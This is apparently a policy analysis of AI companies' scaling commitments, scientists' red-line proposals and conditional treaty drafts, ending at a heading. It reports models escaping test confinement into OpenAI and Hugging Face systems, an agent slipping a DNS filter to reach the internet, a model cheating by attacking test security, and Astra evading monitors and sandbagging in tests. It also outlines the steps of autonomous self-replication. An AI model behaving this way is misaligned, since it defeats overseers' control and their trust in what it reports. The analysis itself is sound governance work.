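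Anthropic has changed its promises the most. Early versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* included a promise to pause if the required safeguards were not ready. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes the version of 24 February 2026 as a substantial change. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now begins with recommendations for the whole industry, followed by Anthropic's own commitments, chiefly a roadmap for its safety work and periodic risk reports, with provision for outside review. Anthropic no longer promises to stop on its own whenever it lacks the safeguards for the next level. Broadly, under an appendix on competitors, it would delay development if it judged that it had a significant lead and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It has not promised to wait if a rival is close behind. Version 3.4, in effect since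 8 July 2026, still has an appendix on competitors.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) keeps a stricter form of commitment. It sets two levels, High and Critical, for each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at Critical also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI promises to "halt further development" at Critical in all three areas until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

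OpenAI may also lower its requirements if another developer develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must then announce the change, keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim. These conditions are closer to METR's original escape clause than to Karnofsky's short one, because the rival must already have developed or released such a model with weaker safeguards, not just be close to having one.

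Google DeepMind's framework was at version 3.0 when METR compared the policies in December 2025. Its thresholds cover misuse, AI research, and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). METR counts it among the policies with conditions for halting both deployment and development. In 2024 Google DeepMind said it would pause further work or add other protective measures if a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready. Since 2025 it has said that whether it adopts the framework's measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

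Restraint at all three companies now depends partly on rivals, though to different degrees. OpenAI still commits to halt whatever its rivals do, with a narrow exception for safeguards. Anthropic's promise to delay is weakest in a close race, when competitive pressure is strongest. A company also has to find out what its rivals have built and how they protect it, but has few lawful ways to do so.

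### Anthropic and biological weapons in 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its level-3 safeguards, the first time it had applied them to any model. By then the trigger for these safeguards was the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled out this ability in every earlier model. It could no longer do so for Claude Opus 4, though it had not established that the model had the ability.

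That was enough under the policy, and it is how a buffer is supposed to work. To limit misuse, Anthropic added classifiers, which are separate models that check requests and answers for content related to such weapons. It also introduced more than a hundred security measures. One limits how quickly data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are a very large file, this limit slows a theft and gives staff time to notice it.

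Anthropic did not have to pause because it had the safeguards ready at release. This supports Karnofsky's argument that a known trigger helps a company plan. But Anthropic had also made the standard easier to meet. Eight days before the release, it revised its policy so that level-3 security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with extensive access to the systems that process the weights. The change may have been justified, since insiders with that much access are very hard to stop, but Anthropic was changing a standard it was about to have to meet, and it didn't need anyone outside the company to agree.

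OpenAI was in a similar position a few weeks later, in June 2025, when its models were approaching the High threshold for biology. It announced stronger safeguards, more testing and additional security. These cases are encouraging about how companies respond to the first serious trigger, because the safeguards were technically feasible and mostly affected a narrow range of requests, and neither company had to stop training. They are much weaker evidence of how companies would respond to triggers that require a long delay.

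### OpenAI's "Critical" rating for Astra

A harder case came in August 2026. OpenAI counts a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find flaws and develop working "zero-day" exploits of all levels of severity in many well-protected critical systems. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. A model also counts as Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

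On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, an unreleased model. It had reached that conclusion the previous night, after a few days of tests. It introduced stricter security requirements and paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them, while other work on the model continued.

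Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a wider slowdown. The company reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run and a significant share of the work on Astra were still on hold. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring required roughly 20 percent as much computation as the work it monitored. However, the company's later account attributes the two-week pause to a security incident in July that did not involve Astra.

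The large training run resumed on 28 August. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known flaws into exploits. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, all in the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it built an attack that broke out of a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer. On 3 September OpenAI released the model broadly as GPT-6 Astra but reserved its most advanced cyber functions for approved users.

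### The promise and the conduct

OpenAI's 2023 framework did not allow the company to keep developing a model whose risk was still rated critical after safeguards. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI no longer rates that remaining risk. Instead, company leaders decide, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group, whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

OpenAI arguably kept to the 2025 text. Until 1 September it had said only that it could not rule out the Critical level. By the time it confirmed the rating, it had published stricter security rules and put them into effect, and it judged the remaining risk acceptable. The halt was meant to last only until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards.

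The weakness of this defence is that OpenAI had not specified the safeguards for Critical, its highest level, beforehand. In 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, when Astra might already have reached that level, it was still promising a revision. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that it was rewriting a document most of which dated from 2023. OpenAI thus wrote the safeguards in a few weeks, when it already needed them and had a valuable product waiting. Two governments that left the same gap in an agreement would have to negotiate the missing standard while one of them already had the model.

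The safeguards were considerably better than earlier ones. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did.

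Monitoring was less reassuring. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Fortune (2026) noted that research, some of it from Anthropic, has found that such reasoning does not always reflect a model's real motives. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI stressed that these results came mostly from tests in which it had asked the model to evade monitoring. But a safeguard that weakens as models improve is a poor basis for a long-term commitment, and another government would find it hard to assess that safeguard from outside.

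The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, later gave independent support for the rating. It reported on 1 December 2026 that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. The test therefore measured what the models could do under conditions that ordinary customers would not have had. The institute considered the result consistent with a Critical rating. This is useful for an agreement between states because it shows that a public institute can make this kind of finding, although the institute published this one three months after the release.

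### A pause without a threshold

OpenAI's most complete stop followed an accident. The company had already had one serious failure in July, when some of its models got past the controls meant to isolate them during a cybersecurity test. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes the episode. The main model involved was an internal research model of about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents used an internal software service to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet.

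OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol itself High, one level below Critical. If the research model had similar abilities, the year's most alarming event came from a model below the level at which OpenAI promised to halt development. The capability trigger was probably too high for this risk, or at least tied to the wrong thing, because the failure depended as much on how the model behaved and how well it was confined as on its abilities.

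The second failure came on 20 September. An agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the filtering of the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the run stopped only after two and a half hours. Under a limit OpenAI had set in August, staff were expected to pause the work if they could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false.

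OpenAI dates the resulting pause from 20 September to 1 October. It first stopped only the affected run, then some days later extended the halt to training, evaluation and most tool use for all its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's reason: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet." A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Once the assumption about internet access had failed, OpenAI could no longer rely on that argument.

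*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes the pause as the company's second in three months. OpenAI said it expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed. During the September halt, it added two independent layers of protection against internet access. It has since built a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researchers' own programs have no way to stop it. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company now relies on several layers of protection from training to release. A model and its safeguards must pass a review before moving from research to use by staff, and again before release.

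These pauses show that a leading company can stop expensive work at short notice and start it again, but they were short, and OpenAI alone decided when to end them. They also suggest a trigger that the Carnegie papers did not develop, which is a model's escape from confinement. People can agree that an escape happened without agreeing on how capable the model is. But some harm may already have occurred by then, and a company or a state could try to conceal the escape. OpenAI has begun to rely more on a different approach. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, it argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. They would then have to justify going ahead even if no test had shown a dangerous capability.

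### The trigger nobody can read

For automated AI research, the evidence does not settle whether a company has reached its trigger. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level if it meets either of two tests. The first is being a research agent better than human scientists. The second is causing an improvement equivalent to a full generation of models in one fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace continuing for several months. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from o1 to o3, which would have to take only about four weeks to meet the second test.

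In November 2026 OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before later stages of training refine it. From these figures, METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) found that the loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The usual relation between compute and loss would have suggested a slowdown.

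The comparison does not show that OpenAI crossed its line, even though seven is more than five. A fall in loss is not the same as a new generation of models, and METR's baseline is a four-year period, while OpenAI's is 2024. The framework also requires that the AI itself cause the improvement, and loss could fall because people had a good idea or the company bought more chips. An inspector would need detailed access to the company's research to separate these causes.

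By contrast, Google DeepMind had reported a month earlier that its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate and that it saw no significant speed-up from AI, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The two companies' reports can both be true, because they concern different companies and different measures. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, gave a somewhat different account in an interview published on 29 November, calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

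This uncertainty is serious because the two levels require very different responses. For a model that speeds up AI research, OpenAI's framework requires only stronger security at High, but at Critical it requires a halt until there are adequate safeguards. The company that would have to halt also holds nearly all the evidence about whether it should. In an agreement between governments, each would have a strong reason to interpret its own figures generously and its rival's with suspicion.

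### Do the thresholds move?

Critics object that companies rewrite their commitments as the triggers approach. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked risks, saying it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported a former OpenAI researcher's complaint that the company was reducing its commitments. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the same revision, found the new text clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together. But it objected that the text generally did not say how certain OpenAI had to be that a safeguard worked, and so "isn't much of a commitment". Anthropic's change to its security standard in May 2025 and its rewriting of the whole policy in 2026 fit the same pattern.

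Some critics have made a more radical proposal, which they call retroactive if-then commitments. They argue that a sensible person in 2020 might well have said that companies should pause if a model deceived people or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done these things, or nearly done them. The critics therefore want companies to act as if they had promised to pause, and to resume only when AI safety researchers agree on the necessary safeguards and the companies have put them in place.

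The argument shows a real danger that people will get used to each new capability and set the next trigger just beyond it, but it is hard to apply as a rule. Nobody actually made the 2020 promise, so anyone can word it to reach the conclusion they prefer. Researchers have also learned since then that a model can deceive in an artificial test without being able to do much damage. A pause that lasts until researchers agree might also never end.

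OpenAI's definition of Critical cyber capability hardly changed between 2023 and 2025, and the company applied it to its most important new model despite strong commercial reasons not to. Anthropic acted on its biological trigger while the evidence was still uncertain. In these two cases the companies kept to their triggers, and most of what they changed was their obligations. OpenAI replaced a bar based on scores with a halt that would end once it had written the safeguards, and Anthropic gave up its general promise to pause.

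Defenders reply that the early versions were always meant to change. OpenAI called its first framework a "living document", and Anthropic says the governance of AI risk should be "iterative". METR found provisions for updating in all twelve policies it compared, including those with no conditions for halting development. Karnofsky had compared the early commitments to the rough first version of a product. This is a good answer to the charge that every revision is a broken promise. Some revisions also made the policies stricter. For instance, OpenAI's 2025 framework deals much more fully than the first with the risk that a model might cause harm while only OpenAI's staff are using it.

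Even if a company is allowed to revise its promise, it still needs a reason for each revision. A change is easier to defend if the company has learned that a risk is smaller, or that another safeguard works better. Anthropic's main reasons in 2026 were partly about competition and politics. In its view, the safeguards at its highest levels were very hard for one company to provide without collective action, and governments had been slow to act. That may well be true, but it does not show that the models had become less dangerous. In August 2026, Anthropic denied that its commitment to safe development had changed, and said that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that had led OpenAI to pause.

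If competition is the main reason for weakening a promise, an agreement that binds the competitors could remove much of that reason. This is partly why developers have since asked governments to act. Such an agreement would also take away the freedom to revise alone. Anthropic could go from version 3.0 to version 3.4 in less than five months without asking anyone, whereas a state would normally need the other parties' consent to change what it owed them. Needing consent would have made it harder for Anthropic to retreat in 2026, and for OpenAI to fill in its missing safeguards in the few weeks between the first warning about Astra and the model's release.

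## Scientists' proposals to governments: automatic triggers and red lines

Several groups of scientists have asked governments to set limits on AI instead of leaving this to companies. Some want rules that take effect automatically when models reach certain capabilities. Others want governments to agree on red lines, meaning capabilities or uses they would prohibit regardless of safeguards.

### Rules that take effect automatically

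Bengio and colleagues proposed automatic rules in an article published in *Science* on 20 May 2024. The 25 authors included Geoffrey Hinton, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and four scholars at Chinese universities. They thought governments' plans fell far short of what rapid progress in AI required. Many of the plans were voluntary, and they often left out military systems and systems still in development.

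The scientists wanted policies that would prepare governments for sudden breakthroughs and that could be adopted even while governments disagreed about how soon those breakthroughs would come. They proposed rules that "automatically trigger when AI hits certain capability milestones". Strict requirements would take effect if AI advanced rapidly and relax if progress slowed.

For example, a law could require developers to protect a model's weights against foreign intelligence services once the model can break into well-defended networks without help. The law would require little beyond regular testing until a model could do this, whether that took one year or ten, and the duty would then apply without a new bill. This approach could also suit states negotiating with one another, because they would agree on the safeguards before knowing whose developers would reach the trigger first.

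It is less clear how requirements would relax, because a slowdown would postpone the next milestone but would not make existing models less dangerous. The aim was probably for the rules to follow actual capabilities rather than a fixed timetable. The proposal does not define the milestones or say who would declare that a model had reached one. That declaration takes judgement even if its consequences are automatic. OpenAI, for example, took more than three weeks to confirm that Astra had reached the Critical level after first being unable to rule it out.

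This article, which later writers often credit with the phrase "if-then commitments", uses it only once, for the companies' interim promises and not for laws or treaties. Its proposals to governments have much the same structure, however. Under them, governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, to halt it if worrying capabilities appear, and to require security against state-level hackers, "until adequate protections are ready". The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, was therefore extending the article's reasoning when it cited the phrase in support of a Conditional AI Safety Treaty.

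The paper also called for governments to see much more of what developers were doing. Developers would register their frontier systems and report incidents, and governments would monitor the use of supercomputers. From the start of a model's development, outside auditors would be able to examine its inner workings and retrain it for tests.

Since tests can miss dangerous capabilities, developers would also have to make a safety case. The scientists argued that this is politically easier than it sounds, because a developer can more easily show that a system is safe when its capabilities are limited. The case would become harder to make as capabilities grew, even if the milestones were not set exactly right. A government would still have to decide which arguments were good enough.

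The article has little on agreements between states. It recommends that national institutions be able to facilitate such agreements but does not specify what they should contain.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, who co-wrote the article, had already convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) near Oxford in October 2023. These meetings bring together Chinese and Western scientists and some governance specialists. The first statement was general. It gave governments, especially those of the leading AI nations, a responsibility to prevent the worst outcomes and rein in reckless competition, according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, from CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley.

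The second meeting, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, was more specific. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes five red lines and describes the list as incomplete:

- **Autonomous replication or improvement.** An AI system must not be capable of copying or improving itself unless people explicitly approve the step and help with it. This includes creating new systems of similar or greater ability.
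- **Power seeking.** No system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- **Assisting weapon development.** No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
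- **Deception.** No system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

The red line on power seeking concerns a system's behaviour, while those on replication, cyberattacks and deception concern its capabilities. GPT-6 Astra probably crosses the line on cyberattacks as the scientists worded it, because it showed this ability when it broke into the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network without human help. Read literally, the red line would mean that nobody should have such a model, but OpenAI, following its own framework, released it with additional safeguards.

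To enforce the lines, the scientists wanted governments to immediately start registering models and training runs above certain thresholds of compute or capability. Registration would let a government see which models and training runs existed within its borders and help it stop dangerous models from spreading. Developers would have to show, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems would not cross the lines. National regulators would adopt globally aligned requirements, and access to global markets would depend on those requirements passing an international audit. The threat of losing access could work well against a country that wants to sell AI services abroad, but it would have little effect on a military laboratory that sells nothing.

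The signatories included the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, senior Chinese officials who met the scientists on the second day expressed enthusiasm for the statement. This is the organisers' account, and the officials' enthusiasm did not commit their government to anything. Karnofsky's September paper for the Carnegie Endowment mentions the Beijing dialogue as a place where people had explored ideas similar to if-then commitments, but the Beijing list consists of prohibitions.

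The scientists combined the two approaches at their next meeting, in Venice in September 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) adds early-warning thresholds, capability levels that indicate a model may be close to crossing a red line. A model below these thresholds would need only limited testing. For a model above them, the developer would have to submit a high-confidence safety case, and states could require independent experts to approve the case before any further training or deployment. The signatories presented this as a way to build on the companies' policies and make them more consistent.

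They also proposed that national safety authorities meet in a new international body and agree on a minimum set of measures, including model registration, incident reporting, tripwires and contingency plans. Over time, the body could set standards for checking that each country was enforcing the safety requirements at home.

The scientists wanted new research into verification methods that would let a state confirm a developer's test results, and eventually another state's declarations of large training runs, without exposing secrets. Possible methods included independent audits, tamper-resistant software records and mechanisms built into AI chips. The scientists did not claim that these methods were ready for use.

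*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) quotes Ya-Qin Zhang as saying after the Venice meeting that many governments, including China's, had used the dialogues' statements as a reference in making policy. Zhang helped found the dialogues and did not name a policy, so his remark is better evidence that the dialogues have access to governments than that they influence them.

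At the fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists concluded that some existing systems already showed both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. The *Special Edition* (2025) from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based consultancy whose chief executive signed the Shanghai statement, notes that earlier statements had placed such risks largely in the future. It also found that much of the rest of the Shanghai statement repeated earlier ones. The scientists again asked for safety assurance from developers and for an international body to coordinate standards and verification. They also called for research into systems that are safe by design.

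The Shanghai red lines were to be verifiable and "behavioral", covering actions that AI must never take. This is a useful change from the Beijing wording because a prohibited action may leave evidence, such as a copy of a model on somebody else's server, whereas an ability can remain hidden until someone finds the right test. IDAIS planned a fifth meeting for early 2026, but the Shanghai statement appears to be its most recent.

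The Shanghai AI Laboratory has tried to put some of this into practice. Its director, Zhou Bowen, proposed yellow warning lines and red lines in July 2024, two months before the Venice meeting. A year later, the laboratory and Concordia AI published a risk framework with early-warning indicators and red lines for areas including cyberattacks, biological risks, deception and self-replication. The laboratory then tested 18 leading models against them. As with the companies' frameworks, a developer wrote the lines itself, but the work shows that one scheme can include both prohibitions and warning thresholds.

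### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

In September 2025 a much broader group took up the idea in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN General Assembly. It urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them operational, "with robust enforcement mechanisms". Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, run the campaign.

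More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed, including 15 winners of Nobel or Turing prizes and 11 former heads of state or ministers. The signatories include Hinton, Bengio, the economist Joseph Stiglitz, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who led the international body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, also signed, and the Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation. No sitting head of government is listed.

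The campaign probably won such wide support more easily because it does not endorse any particular red line. It offers examples and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Some of the examples concern uses of AI, such as giving it authority to launch nuclear weapons, and others concern the behaviour of AI systems, such as replicating without authorisation.

The organisers of six workshops in five countries report that participants repeatedly identified the same six areas of concern: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. However, The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026), written after one of these workshops with 76 experts from 16 countries, cautions that the specific lines it lists do not represent full consensus among the participants.

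The organisers' plan was also more modest than their demand for an enforceable agreement by the end of 2026. Even if every step had succeeded, governments would only have been starting to negotiate a treaty by then. The organisers suggested that states endorse initial red lines at the summit in India in February 2026 and define them further at a UN dialogue in Geneva in July. By the end of the year, either the General Assembly would invite negotiations or a group of willing states would launch them.

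By early December 2026, with less than four weeks left, governments had reached no such agreement. One reason may be that they had other priorities. The consultations before the Geneva dialogue drew over 1,500 written submissions, and Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* reports that governments were the only group to rank building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

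Red lines still had support at the UN in September 2026, when the High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, backed them (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). But later that month President Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). An agreement without the United States would leave out several of the leading developers.

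The campaign's organisers adjusted their request two days after Trump's speech. In AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), they and other civil society groups recalled the original deadline and welcomed a declaration by more than 27 heads of state and government that AI must remain under human control. They asked governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build more capable AI, "until it can be done safely". They proposed that states start from the companies' own limits to set a common threshold, which independent bodies would verify, and urged states to open negotiations at once. Because the proposed limit was conditional on safety, the organisers had moved towards an if-then commitment on recursive self-improvement.

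On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). His deadline is almost a year later than the Call's. His goal also differs, because a framework for managing risks need not prohibit anything.

### Autonomous replication under each approach

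The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* defines red lines as prohibitions that hold under any circumstances. An if-then commitment instead allows a dangerous capability once the required safeguards exist. Supporters do not always distinguish between the two. As an example of red lines already in operation, the campaign's organisers cite OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical capability level until it has specified adequate safeguards. This promise does not meet the campaign's definition, because development can resume once those safeguards are specified.

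Autonomous replication is on both the Beijing list and the campaign's list of examples. To replicate, a system would have to obtain its own weights, find or pay for computers powerful enough to run them, install a working copy and prevent people from shutting it down. Bengio and colleagues compare the danger to computer worms, which have long been able to spread and avoid detection. The campaign cites a 2024 evaluation by Google DeepMind in which the median expert forecast for this capability was 2027.

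The campaign's example of a red line would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying a system "capable of" replicating itself without explicit human authorisation. If "capable" refers to the model's skills, a developer breaks the rule by having the model, even in a sealed data centre. If it refers to what the model could do where it is kept, a developer can comply by confining the model well enough, which makes the prohibition hard to distinguish from an if-then commitment. Negotiators would have to choose between these readings.

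An if-then commitment could use a test of autonomous replication as its trigger. On an isolated network, testers would give the model access to a copy of its weights and a small budget. The model would meet the trigger if it set up a working copy on another machine and kept it running despite attempts to stop it. The developer would then have to keep the model away from its own weights, limit how much data can leave the systems that store them, block live internet access during training, and be able to shut everything down quickly. Until these safeguards were in place, the developer could not train the model further or let staff use it. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, took roughly this approach and made early signs of autonomous replication one of the triggers for its level-3 safeguards.

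The best argument for banning AI that copies itself without permission is that the harm may be irreversible. Once copies are running on unknown machines, safeguards at the original laboratory cannot stop them, so a single failure of those safeguards is too many. OpenAI's controls on internet access failed in both July and September 2026. A ban also avoids arguments about whether safeguards are adequate, a question on which developers with valuable models have a strong incentive to judge in their own favor. States would give up little by prohibiting unauthorized self-copying, because almost no legitimate product needs it. They would give up far more by also prohibiting AI that improves itself, the other half of the Beijing line, because developers now rely on AI for a growing share of their research.

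However, a ban on the ability to self-replicate might cover most useful AI agents. Renting a server, moving large files and installing software are ordinary computing tasks, and a model that does them well could probably copy itself if it had access to its weights. No developer could prove that its model lacked the ability, and states would be tempted to interpret the rule so narrowly that it prohibited nothing. A ban also leaves open what should happen when a developer discovers the ability in a model it has already trained. The developer could delete the model, but a government that suspected its rivals of keeping theirs would be reluctant to order this.

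An if-then commitment settles in advance which safeguards must be in place if a model gains a dangerous capability. It also lets researchers study the capability under controlled conditions, and it places little burden on developers until a model comes near the trigger. Critics object that developers would be racing towards the danger and hoping to stop in time. An agreement between states faces a further difficulty, because the safeguards must keep working for as long as the model exists, and other governments would need continuing evidence of this from inside the data centre. A ban on the capability would need equally intrusive inspections, because outsiders cannot tell what a model in a sealed laboratory can do.

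States could instead prohibit the act and attach conditions to the capability. They already do something similar with dangerous pathogens. The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons outright but permits peaceful work with the same organisms, which national safety rules govern. For AI, no developer or government would be allowed to let a system copy itself beyond human control, and any model that passed the replication test would have to remain under agreed safeguards. The scientists' statements from Venice and Shanghai together amount to roughly this arrangement. Most of the protection would have to come from the conditions on the capability, with a generous buffer before the trigger, because other states might learn of a breach of the ban only after a copy had escaped.

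## Treaty drafts: a conditional treaty and a treaty that begins with a limit

The scientists' statements call for thresholds, safety cases and an international body, but do not include a draft treaty. Several researchers have tried to draft one, and their proposals follow two designs. In one, states let AI development continue and promise to stop it if it becomes too dangerous. In the other, states begin by limiting how much computation anyone may use to train a model, and raise the limit when they have good reason to think it is safe to do so.

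### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory proposed the Conditional AI Safety Treaty in TIME in November 2024. He wanted a treaty that governments might accept more readily than the immediate global pause that campaign groups such as PauseAI were demanding. The signatories, including at least the United States and China, would agree to halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders "once we get too close to loss of control". Loss of control means people could no longer correct an AI system or shut it down.

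Barten thought all the AI of 2024 was far below that level, so the treaty would not have affected it. Systems built for a single task, such as climate modelling, would also remain unrestricted. Developers could build more general systems later if they could show a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002 percent a year, a figure he took from nuclear reactor safety.

Scholefield and colleagues, who include Barten, developed the idea in March 2025. They recommend a treaty with four main steps:

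1. A compute threshold selects the models that need oversight. The AI security institutes choose the figure, decide how to calculate it and revise it over time.
2. The institutes, or other public bodies, audit each selected model at intervals during its development. They can examine its inner workings as well as its answers, which at most means seeing the weights and retraining the model for tests.
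3. Auditors, possibly from accredited private firms, check the developer's security, its procedures for managing risk and whether its staff take safety seriously.
4. If the institutes find that a model poses an unacceptable risk, the state concerned must make sure that its development pauses.

The first step only determines which models the institutes examine, so a developer could go far above the compute threshold and continue as long as the institutes were satisfied. To find the models, states would require cloud companies to report how much computation their customers use. They would also track chips through customs and financial records, look for data centres by satellite, and inspect sites. Ideally the treaty would cover military as well as civilian models. Some proposals would let a joint international laboratory build models that nobody else may build, but Scholefield and colleagues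 include no such exemption.

The trigger changed between the two versions. The 2024 version would stop training when AI was nearly able to escape human control. In the 2025 version, the trigger was an institute's judgement that a model's risk was unacceptable, whether from loss of control, another malfunction or misuse. The new trigger covers more dangers and lets the institutes consider evidence that a capability test leaves out, such as how well the developer protects the weights, but it is much less definite. In *New AI safety treaty paper out!* (2025), the post that announced the paper, Barten described the original proposal in the new terms, as a pause when institutes determine that the risks have become unacceptable. That description was partly justified, since the TIME article already let the institutes decide how close to loss of control was too close.

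The second version also narrowed the obligation. A state has to pause only the particular model that its own institute or the others have found too dangerous, whereas the first version would have required every signatory to halt all potentially unsafe training. The narrower obligation is less burdensome overall, but the state with the most advanced model would probably have to stop first while its rivals caught up. The first version would have spread the burden more evenly.

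### Leaving the decision to the institutes

Barten also posted his article on a discussion forum, where it now appears as *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* (2024). The original headline had announced a solution, and a commenter, harfe, called it clickbait because the article left crucial details for the institutes to work out later. Barten replied that the headline had come from TIME and that he had changed it. He still believed there was a solution, but said he was only outlining it and that others would have to fill in a lot, including the crucial question of when to pause.

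The reply is fair but incomplete. Treaties often leave technical decisions to experts, and a figure written into the text in 2024 might well have been wrong by 2026. But delegation works best when the experts have an accepted method, and Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's own view that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who recommends starting from an experiment that would persuade policymakers and the public to accept a pause, then designing practical tests from it. This is close to Karnofsky's limit evaluation, and it would give the institutes a firmer basis for judgment than a general impression of risk.

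Even with better tests, the institutes would have to decide how much risk is acceptable, which is partly a political question. The paper suggests they could require developers to show that risks are below a numerical limit. Its example is the US nuclear regulator's goal that a reactor's annual chance of core damage should be below 1 in 10,000, five times the figure in TIME. But the choice between these numbers matters little while nobody can calculate the corresponding figure for a new AI model.

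The institutes are also government bodies. Barten chose them because they are independent of the companies, but under a treaty between rivals they would also need to be independent of their own governments. An institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models developed in its own country, so the others would have to accept its results. China had no official national institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, although researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work. The paper gives an international network of institutes authority over pauses but doesn't explain what would happen if the American and Chinese members disagreed. It suggests that an international institution might carry out inspections to reduce suspicion.

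### Early compute caps

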